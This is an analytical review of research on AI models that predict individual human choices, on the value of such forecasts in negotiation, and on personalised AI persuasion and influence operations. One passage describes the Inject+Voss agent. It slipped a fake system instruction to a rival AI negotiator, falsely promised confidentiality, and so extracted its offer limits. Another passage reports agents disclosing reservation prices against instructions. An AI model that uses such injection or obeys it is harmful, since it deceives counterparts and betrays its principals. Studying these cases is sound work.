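Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to predict a person's next choice in an experiment from the instructions and everything the person has done so far. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They kept 10% of the participants out of training and tested the model on them. Yellin and colleagues do not report such a test for the Large Behavioral Model.

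The researchers scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models of each task. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. These percentages don't measure how often the models predicted the right choice. The paper does report an accuracy of 64%, but only for simulations of a task in which Centaur predicted how people would play certain economic games.

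Centaur still predicted choices better than the alternative models when Binz and colleagues gave a familiar task a new cover story, and when they added a third option to a two-option task.

A model can get a good score of this kind largely by copying the person's last move. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap without warning. Suppose a player chooses the left option 55 times and then the right one 45 times. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and wrong only when she switches.

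Namazova and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play by itself, feeding back its own choices in place of a person's. In some runs it never switched options after the odds had swapped. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning predicted single choices less well but switched more convincingly. For this task the researchers compared the models with a standard learning formula, not with human players. They did use human data for a second task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do on the same task, but they used different measures.

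Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from the prompt to see what Centaur relied on, using the four tasks on which it had performed best. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions, and on two when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, although it did better with the full text.

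Another version replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the option labelled J, and Centaur kept predicting human choices. This is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems, because the prompt still showed a person who had ignored the order many times, and a good forecaster would expect her to ignore it again.

Patterns in a target's past choices are good evidence of what she will do in similar situations. They help much less when a user describes a situation she has never faced, because the model then has to predict how the new situation will change her behaviour.

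Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it models behaviour without cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. These objections matter less to someone who only wants a forecast. For misuse, it matters more that Peng and colleagues got worse results when they based digital twins on Centaur than when they used GPT.

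### Why success with populations does not carry over

In Huang and colleagues' BehaviorBench, Centaur ranked second for populations and eighteenth for individuals. This can happen because the predictions that best match a population are not the ones most often right about individuals. Suppose 70% of sellers refuse a certain offer, and two models cannot tell one seller from another. A model that outputs "refuse" at random 70% of the time reproduces the population's refusal rate, but it agrees with a given seller only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always outputs "refuse" is right about 70% of sellers but describes a population in which nobody accepts.

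Researchers have much more strategic data on populations than on any one person. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) analyses more than 90,000 decisions in 2,416 two-player games, in which a table shows the payoffs for each combination of choices. About 37 decisions per game are enough for a rough estimate of how people in general play each one. People found their best response less often in more complex games. A negotiator might therefore make an offer complicated, but could not predict from this finding whether it would confuse the particular person across the table.

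A model that correctly predicts how groups differ can still be wrong about a particular person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, on types of opinion survey included in its training. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that 60% of older voters and 50% of younger voters support a policy. A guess that a particular older voter supports it would still have a 40% chance of being wrong.

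Models may match a population's behavior without detailed information about individuals. In 2024, Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on AI models of individual people and compared the effect sizes with those in real participants. The correlation was 0.98 for models given interviews and 0.93 for models given only demographic facts, although five experiments are too few to measure the difference well.

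BehaviorBench shows that current models are far from predicting individuals accurately. The best of the 20 models Huang and colleagues tested correctly predicted a person's answer to a personality question 32.4% of the time when given the person's demographic details. When the models were instead given all the person's other answers to the questionnaire, the best was right 49.0% of the time.

In economic games with choices from 0 to 100, the best model predicted a player's next choice with an average error of 17.7 points when it had the player's earlier rounds of the same game. When models had only the player's choices in other games, the smallest average error was 24.8 points. Guessing 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points if people's choices were spread evenly across the range.

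General language models also tend to play games differently from people, which makes them poor stand-ins for a human opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models at repeated rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 computer opponents. The strongest models won more often than people did. The researchers also searched for simple programs that reproduced the people's and the models' choices. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro represented the opponent in a more complex way than the program for people did. But the models were playing to win and weren't instructed to imitate anyone, so persona prompting might narrow the gap.

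Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 comparisons of people and language models. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical optimum. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. Most of these models are now old. Teo proposes writing a human choice as

*y* = *y*_strategic + δ

where *y*_strategic is the textbook solution and δ is the human departure from it. On this account, models reproduce the textbook part of familiar games from their training data and miss δ. If that is right, they miss what a hostile user most wants to know, such as whether a particular seller will turn down a profitable offer because it insults her.

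A model that plays like people in one set of games may diverge from them in another. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on all 144 basic types of game with two players and two options. Two versions of one model, Qwen2.5, chose almost identically, but measurements of their internal activity showed that a signal for the payoffs contributed to the choice in only one of them. Two such models could therefore choose differently when the incentives change.

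### Why high stakes make prediction harder

People face no consequences for their survey answers and often prefer ones that reflect well on them. Peng and colleagues' digital twins matched people less well on questions where one answer was socially desirable. The volunteers who supplied data for the Large Behavioral Model also described choices without facing their consequences. In Park and colleagues' tests, interview data improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games played for money, although the games differed from the survey in other ways too.

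High-stakes choices are also rare, so most of even a good model's alarms can be false. Suppose a leader escalates on 10 days out of 1,000. A model detects 8 of those days and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 990. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, but only 8 of its 107 alarms, about 7%, are correct. Having so few events also makes the model hard to check. If it correctly predicts 8 of a leader's 10 past decisions, a 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

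Circumstances change between when the data is collected and when the person decides. Park and colleagues measured people's consistency over two weeks, whereas a user may have to rely on statements that are years old. In a crisis, the target may also face a choice unlike any she has made before. Results from BehaviorBench suggest that such choices are harder to predict, since the models' error was larger when they had to predict a player's choices in a new game. This comparison is rough because the two tests did not use all the same games.

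Most of these tests leave out the other side's reactions. A survey question does not change in response to the answer, and many of the games involved a single decision. In a negotiation, the forecast changes what happens next. The van buyer offers €8,100 on a model's advice, whereas the low offers in its training data came from buyers who had other reasons, such as a visible fault in the van. Sellers who accepted those offers may not accept his. People may also play differently if they know they face an AI. In one experiment that Teo cites, people chose significantly lower numbers in the Beauty Contest against language models than against other people, which brought them closer to the theoretical solution.

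No published test appears to combine a current model, new participants and high-stakes real decisions. Park and colleagues' 2026 revision uses a current model and real money, but it covers the same 1,052 people and the same short games as in 2024. Binz and colleagues tested new people, but on laboratory tasks and with a base model from 2024. BehaviorBench includes models from 2026 but relies on records of economics games and personality questionnaires.

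### Several choices in a row

A negotiation or a crisis usually involves a series of decisions, and a model is less likely to predict the whole series correctly than a single decision. The Large Behavioral Model predicted about 62% of choices correctly when given 20 traits. If its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts five choices in a row correctly is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for other hit rates.

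| Hit rate per choice | 3 in a row | 5 in a row | 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

Errors are probably not independent. A model's predictions about one person will tend to be right or wrong together, because they rely on the same estimate of traits such as how cautious she is. In the extreme case, a model would predict every choice correctly for 62% of people and every choice wrongly for the rest, so its chance of getting five in a row right would be 62%. The true chance for a model with a 62% hit rate therefore probably lies between 9%, the figure if errors were independent, and 62%.

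The length of the series matters less to a user who can adjust along the way. The van buyer hears the seller's reply to his first offer before he makes a second, so he needs only one forecast at a time, and he may learn more from her reply than he did from her trait profile. But suppose a government blockades a port because it expects its rival to protest, then negotiate, then give way. It has to commit itself before it sees any of those steps. If each forecast has a 62% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three would be right only 24% of the time.

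## What does a negotiator gain by predicting the other side?

How much a negotiator gains from a forecast depends on its precision, and the person he predicts does not always lose. A simple model of a sale gives exact figures for both sides. In this model, a seller with no costs names one price, and a buyer accepts or rejects it. The most she would pay, called her value, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

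If the seller knows nothing more about her, she accepts a price of *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so he earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. His best price is 0.50, which earns him 0.25. Buyers gain the difference between their value and the price, which averages 0.125 when the half who don't buy are counted as gaining nothing. The missed sales are a pure loss, because those buyers valued the good and it would have cost the seller nothing.

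A seller with a perfect model of the buyer charges exactly what the item is worth to her. Every sale goes through, he earns 0.50 on average, and she gains nothing.

Real forecasts are cruder. Suppose the seller has only a signal, high or low, of whether her value exceeds one half, and the signal is right 80% of the time. After a high signal his best price is still 0.50. Four in five of these buyers accept, so he earns 0.40. After a low signal, a price below 0.50 succeeds with probability

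0.2 + 1.6(0.5 − *p*) = 1 − 1.6*p*

where 0.2 is the chance that her value exceeds one half after all, and the next term is the chance that it lies between *p* and one half. He therefore earns *p*(1 − 1.6*p*). This is largest at a price of 0.3125, where half of the buyers accept and he earns 0.156. The two signals are equally common, so he averages 0.278.

The buyer now keeps 0.158 on average, more than when the seller knew nothing about her. Nobody pays more than before, since neither price exceeds 0.50. Buyers with values between 0.3125 and 0.50 can now usually buy, and one in five of those with higher values gets the low price by mistake. These mistakes account for more than half of the buyers' gain.

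### Why crude predictions can help the target

The table shows what happens as the seller's knowledge becomes finer.

| What the seller knows about the buyer's value | Seller earns | Buyer keeps | Lost in missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Which half it is in, right 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.158 | 0.064 |
| Which half it is in, always right | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
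| Which quarter it is in | 0.391 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| Which tenth it is in | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

A crude forecast gives the seller a reason to cut his price for people who probably wouldn't have bought, but it doesn't tell him enough to charge the others more. A finer forecast lets him do both. If he knows which quarter of the range a buyer's value is in, he can charge buyers with values above 0.75 a price of 0.75 instead of 0.50.

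The buyers' surplus also depends on where the signal divides them. A perfect signal of whether a buyer's value exceeds 0.75 sorts buyers into only two groups, yet it leaves them an average surplus of just 0.102, because the seller's best prices are then 0.75 for the higher group and 0.375 for the lower.

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) worked out how much the seller and the buyers can each gain when the seller has such information. The seller must earn at least what he would by charging a single price, buyers can't end up worse off than if they bought nothing, and the two sides together can't gain more than the good is worth to the buyers. They proved that every outcome within these limits is possible if the buyers are divided into the right groups. In the example, buyers could gain anywhere from 0 to 0.25 while the seller still earned 0.25.

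Buyers do best when the groups mix people with high and low values. Suppose four of ten buyers value a good at €1 and six value it at €2. With a single price, the seller charges €2 and earns €12, and no buyer gains from the trade. Now suppose he can tell only which of two groups each buyer belongs to. The larger group has four buyers of each kind, and the smaller has the other two high-value buyers. In the larger group he earns €8 whether he charges €1 or €2, so he loses nothing by charging €1. If he does, the four high-value buyers there save €1 each, and he still earns €12 in total. Moving one of them to the smaller group would make €1 the more profitable price in the larger group. If he could identify every buyer's value, he would earn €16 and the buyers would gain nothing.

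The result therefore depends largely on who chooses the information. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an internet company selling data to producers has an incentive to sell as much of it as possible, whereas a company that wanted to help consumers would group them as in this example. A negotiator who commissions a digital twin of his counterpart chooses the information for himself and will want the exact value.

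Current models are far from giving the seller this information. Digital twins built from 500 answers from a person, described in the previous section, put people on the correct side of the average about 56% of the time. With a signal that weak, the seller would earn 0.252, less than 1% more than with no signal, and the buyer would keep 0.138.

A seller who trusts a good forecast too much can earn less than he would without it. Suppose his model is always off by 0.1, too high half the time and too low the other half. If he charges the forecast price, he loses the sale whenever the forecast is too high and earns about 0.20 on average, less than if he had ignored the model and charged 0.50. If he charges 0.1 less than the forecast, every buyer accepts and he earns 0.41. To choose that discount, he needs to know how wrong the model tends to be.

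### Prices and wages set from personal data

Firms with many customers can use such forecasts to set personalised prices. According to the summary in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Dubé and Misra (2023) estimated that personalised prices set by machine learning substantially increase sellers' profits in real markets, with ambiguous effects on consumer welfare. According to the same summary, Shiller (2020) showed that browsing histories alone are highly effective for estimating the most a person will pay.

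These studies are the closest evidence on what a user gains from predicting a human target, because they are about real people. But a shop that posts a price doesn't bargain, and it can learn from thousands of sales which data predict a purchase. Someone negotiating the sale of a family business has no such record.

The same arithmetic applies to wages, with the roles reversed. Suppose a worker is worth 1 to an employer, and the lowest wage she would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An employer who knows only this offers 0.50, while one who knows her exact minimum offers that and keeps the whole gain from hiring her. A rival employer's offer protects her better than keeping her minimum secret, because it raises the lowest wage she will accept, as the dealer's offer did for the van seller.

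In surveys by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), reported in *Personalised Pricing*, a majority of consumers considered online price discrimination unfair and favoured a ban, and most thought that stores should tell customers about it. The researchers saw no sign that companies were disclosing it, and without disclosure it is hard for outsiders to establish how common the practice is.

### Experiments with AI negotiators

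Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Researchers have mostly tested such agents against each other.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over purchases, tenancies and jobs. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, while dominant ones got better terms when they did agree.

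The competition did not test prediction separately, but two of the most successful agents used information about their counterparts. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the winner, NegoMate, considered the other side's priorities before making offers. It also worked through its own goals, trade-offs and possible concessions, so it is unclear how much considering the other side's priorities helped.

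Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, slipping instructions to an AI model into the text it receives. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening one to its best and final one, and assured it that the answers would stay hidden. When the counterpart later proposed worse terms than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on counterparts. Its success suggests that knowing the other side's real limit helps in a single deal. However, it learned that limit by tricking an AI model, and Walsh notes that people would probably see through such a request.

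In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, colour and warranty. In some runs, they directly gave one side a ranked list of what the other wanted. They scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal.

When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be chance. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, which is probably a real gain. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much. The agents' written reasoning showed that they generally understood the other side's priorities, but they tended to concede on those points without getting anything in return. Telling the agents to pair every concession with a demand did not make the deals more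 efficient.

Inject+Voss may have done better because it learned which offers its counterpart was prepared to make, and its creator had told it how to exploit them. The agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had only a ranking of priorities and had to work out how to use it.

Agents also gain more when they have a procedure for turning a forecast into a move. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents played the same negotiation game repeatedly. Before each move, one agent had a language model imitate the opponent, based on earlier rounds. The agent drafted five possible moves, simulated the rest of the negotiation after each and chose the one with the highest simulated reward. The researchers tested this method on three more models, each in four roles. In all 12 cases it did better than the same model without the method,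 though some margins were small compared with the statistical error.

Part of this gain came from having several moves to choose from. Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which a model rated the candidate moves without simulating the opponent. It achieved 98% of the full method's gain when Qwen3 was the seller but only 40% when Qwen3 was the buyer, so simulating the opponent mattered much more for the buyer.

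Both of these experiments gave agents a lot of information. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well a model can predict an unfamiliar agent from a few past games. Their targets were 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition. The researchers gave a statistical model the offers, the state of the game, and the internal activity of a small language model that had read the negotiation so far. The statistical model also had data on 13 other agents and up to 16 earlier games by the target.

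The researchers measured how often the model rated an offer that the target accepted above one that it refused. Guessing would score 0.5. In games about dividing a sum of money, the best version scored 0.67 when it had seen none of the target's earlier games and 0.83 when it had seen 16. In price negotiations the score rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, so most of the model's accuracy there came from knowing how agents behave in general. When two agents were dividing $10,000, the model's typical error in predicting the target's next offer was $473. Asking a much larger language model to predict the target directly gave worse results.

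In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos needed only 5 to 10 test scenarios per model to explain an average of 51% of the variation in the models' choices in new scenarios. Neither study had anyone bargain using the predictions, so both measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether they increased profit.

None of these experiments gave negotiators a model of the actual person they were negotiating with, and apparently no other published experiment has. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) included 216 people, but its purpose was to compare them with language models and with agents that use Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. A negotiator can therefore gain overall despite many refusals,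 as the van buyer would with his low offer.

### What the target can do about it

A target can protect herself by choosing at random, like the fugitive at the three bridges. Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1. If the target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who knows this can play paper every time. He wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so she loses 0.25 per round on average. If she plays each option a third of the time at random, he can do no better than break even on average.

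Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often protects a player from being exploited, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who plays rock too often, whereas always playing paper would. Liu and colleagues prove that in their negotiation games, too, no single strategy is best against every opponent. The learning rule behind their method therefore responds to the opponent's past behaviour, with some random noise added so that the opponent can't exploit it.

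In a negotiation, mixing means refusing some profitable offers at random. Offering €8,100 makes sense for the van buyer only if the seller accepts it at least 53% of the time, so if he knows that she accepts it only half the time, he will offer €9,000 instead. If he doesn't know, he will make the low offer anyway, and she loses €100 when she refuses it, because the dealer would pay her only €8,000. Random refusals therefore suit a purchasing manager, who can build a reputation over many deals, better than someone selling one van.

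A target can protect herself by committing to a choice that she wants the other side to predict. Suppose the van seller signs a contract to pay a friend €1,000 if she sells to this buyer for less than €9,000. Any such sale would leave her with less than the dealer's €8,000, so she will refuse. The buyer can then do no better than offer €9,000, provided that he sees the contract and believes she can't cancel it. An accurate model of her would help her here, because the buyer could use it to confirm that she will refuse. But if both sides commit themselves, they can lose a deal that could have suited both. That would happen here if the buyer had already bound himself to pay at most €8,500.

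She could also delegate the negotiation to an AI agent with fixed instructions. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents are good at sticking to an assigned manner because the other side's behaviour affects them less than it affects people. They can stay firm when a counterpart appeals to their emotions, and a hostile negotiation does not affect how they approach the next one.

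But an agent may give away what its user wants to hide. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers run by three small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. These models are now old, and newer ones may disclose less. According to *When Agents Shop for You*, an agent that faithfully imitates how its user shops can indirectly reveal how much she would pay, even to a seller with no browsing history or other data on her.

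An agent's consistency also makes it easier to predict. Shapira and colleagues needed only a few past games to improve their forecasts of an agent's decisions. A company that uses the same agent in every deal gives regular counterparts a similar record of the agent's past decisions.

Concealing data is the most direct defence. The van seller can keep the dealer's offer to herself, and consumers can browse anonymously, as Acquisti and Varian allowed in their 2005 model of pricing based on past behaviour. Faking data works only while the other side trusts it. If every buyer in the price example learns to produce a low signal, the price is 0.3125 for all of them. They keep 0.236 on average, while the seller earns 0.215, less than he would with no signal. Once he notices, he ignores the signal and returns to a price of 0.50. Buyers with low values then lose the discount that an honest signal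 gave them.

The target can also use a model. Liu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents trade resources they value differently, so both can gain. The agents' combined gain was highest when both simulated their opponent. This result may not extend to haggling over a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, two perfect predictors would both have to choose at random, with equal odds for each move, and neither would gain from predicting.

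These defences are least useful to people with poor alternatives. In Walsh's article, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, notes that someone in this position may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. A job applicant with no other offer can't risk refusing at random or binding herself to a high minimum. She is also less likely than her employer to have a model or the data to build one.

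### Gains for both sides

Much of the help AI can give a negotiator does not require a model of the counterpart. The Program on Negotiation describes ACE, a coaching system that identifies a user's mistakes in a practice negotiation and gives feedback on them. In an experiment with two consecutive negotiations, this feedback improved people's performance significantly compared with no feedback or another kind of feedback. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* predicts that AI will greatly expand access to practice. A simulator of the actual counterpart might make practice more realistic, but if it is inaccurate, the user will prepare for the wrong behavior.

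Better information can also save deals that would otherwise fail. When the seller in the price example knows nothing about the buyer, missed sales lose a quarter of the possible gains from trade. Even the 80% signal recovers about half of that loss, and the buyer and seller share the recovered gains.

Cosentino and colleagues found that when both of their agents knew each other's priorities, the agents reached more efficient deals but failed to agree more often. The average distance from a deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on the researchers' scale, while the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%.

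A mediator can use what both sides know without passing it on to either. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, after the two parties had reached a deal, an AI mediator interviewed each of them in confidence and then proposed a revised deal. The original deal stood unless both parties accepted the revision. Participants adopted the proposal 87% of the time, which suggests that their first agreements had often missed possible gains.

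This mediator learned what people wanted by asking them, so it needed no trait profile or digital twin. But it depended on honest answers, and Bergemann and colleagues explain why a mediator may not get them. Even if an intermediary uses information about buyers only for their benefit, a buyer can gain by misreporting how much she values the good. In the example with ten buyers, the two in the smaller group pay €2 for the good, and each would save €1 by claiming to value it at €1.

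## Does modelling individuals make influence operations more effective?

In one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, giving a model information about the listener made its arguments more effective by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Analysts worry about a more ambitious method, in which an operator tests messages on a digital twin of the target before sending any.

### The test-and-select loop

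The operator starts by profiling the target. He then drafts many messages, tests each one on a model of her, and sends the one the model predicts will work best. Finally, he uses her reaction to correct the model before the next round.

His gain depends on how well the simulator ranks the messages. Suppose the messages' real effects on the target follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the simulator's forecasts have a correlation of *r* with those effects. If he picks the message with the best forecast out of *n*, he can expect it to beat an average message by

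gain = *r* × σ × E[max of *n*]

Here E[max of *n*] is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws it is about 1.87, so the highest of 20 forecasts is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average forecast. Part of that lead is forecasting error, so the real effect of the message with the highest forecast is, on average, only *r* × 1.87 standard deviations above the average effect.

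The table gives the gain in percentage points when σ is 1 point.

| Messages tested | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

Language models have made drafting messages almost effortless, but extra drafts cannot make up for poor forecasts. Picking from five messages with a good simulator works better than picking from 1,000 with a weak one. A weak simulator can also overstate the gain. If its forecasts vary as much as the real effects, it will predict that its top choice of 20 messages will do 1.87 points better than average, which is five times the actual gain.

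Learning from reactions is hard when there is only one target. Suppose people's opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two messages, an operator would need to send each message to about 9,800 people. A political campaign can reach that many people, but someone trying to influence a single official gets one reaction at a time and never learns how she would have responded to the other message.

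Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a working version of the selection step in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.32 points. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

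The same method added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. In the formula, that is a smaller σ. The reward model had also learned from tens of thousands of real persuasion attempts, and nobody has that many for a single person.

Simulated audiences can wrongly predict whether a message works at all. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 research survey, describes an experiment in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. Real participants who used the personalised chatbots behaved no differently from those who used chatbots without personalisation. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), the developers of a test called PersuasionBench found that models were good at writing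 persuasive text but notably weak at simulating how persuasion unfolds.

### Experiments with personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most strongly suggested a large effect. In it, 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

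When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81% figure compares an AI with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal facts. When GPT-4 was compared with and without those facts, the odds were 49% higher with them, but the interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). In their *Author Correction* (2026), they changed the *p*-value to 0.07 and wrote that the comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalisation.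 They had also found little difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

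The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The first added the participant's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, to the prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with that information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant. The third used a reward model with all of this information to choose among draft replies, much as in the loop above. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

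Other changes increased persuasion more. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, was less effective than the plain instruction.

An earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes were no more persuasive than its generic messages. Critics warned against reading too much into this result, and the researchers agreed. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) notes that they had called the result a possible lower bound because they had tested one model with one kind of prompt. The later figure of 0.43 points is only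 slightly higher.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The researchers suggest that people find a mismatched appeal less relevant than a generic one. The formula for the loop treats a poor forecast as uninformative but harmless, so it leaves out this effect. An operator with an inaccurate profile may get better results by ignoring it.

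AI models can be very persuasive without a profile of the person they are talking to, so an influence operation can use them without modelling individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both people's actions and their opinions.

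### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Salvi's team and Hackenburg's comes from the choice of comparison. The large effect is the difference between a personalised AI and a human debater, while the small one is the difference between the same kind of AI with and without personal data. Both teams made the second comparison, but Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4. Their confidence interval includes both no benefit and a very large one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

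The format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while one of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. A debater with room for only a few sentences may gain more from knowing which argument suits the listener. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the format affected their results.

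Studies also differ in whether they measure how persuasive a message seems or whether it changes opinions or behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in experiments on charitable giving, changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. An operator who judges his messages by friendly replies could therefore train his model on the wrong signal.

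Even with perfect data, modelling the individual helps only if messages work differently on different people. Suppose an operator has 20 messages whose effects on the target vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 80% of that variance is common to everyone. If he knows only which message works best on people in general, he gains 1.67 points. If he also has a perfect model of how the target differs from other people, he gains 1.87 points, only 0.20 more. If only 20% of the variance were common to everyone, the same model would add about 1 point.

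Hackenburg and Margetts explain their result similarly, suggesting that the strongest case for a policy may depend more on the issue than on the audience. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what narrow demographic groups believe. Another reason applies in conversation, where an AI without a profile can learn about the listener from what she writes.

Psychological traits may be more useful than demographic facts. The survey of the research also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT adapted messages to people's psychological profiles. These messages were generally more persuasive than generic or mismatched ones. The effect was stronger for openness and extraversion than for other traits, and varied by subject. But an operator who has to infer those traits from a stranger's posts will often get them wrong.

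### The GoLaxy documents

The best-documented case of profiling for influence involves GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described leaked company documents in 2025, and that September the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages. The archive's introduction, *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes a firm that collects data, builds precise profiles and spreads large-scale AI-driven propaganda.

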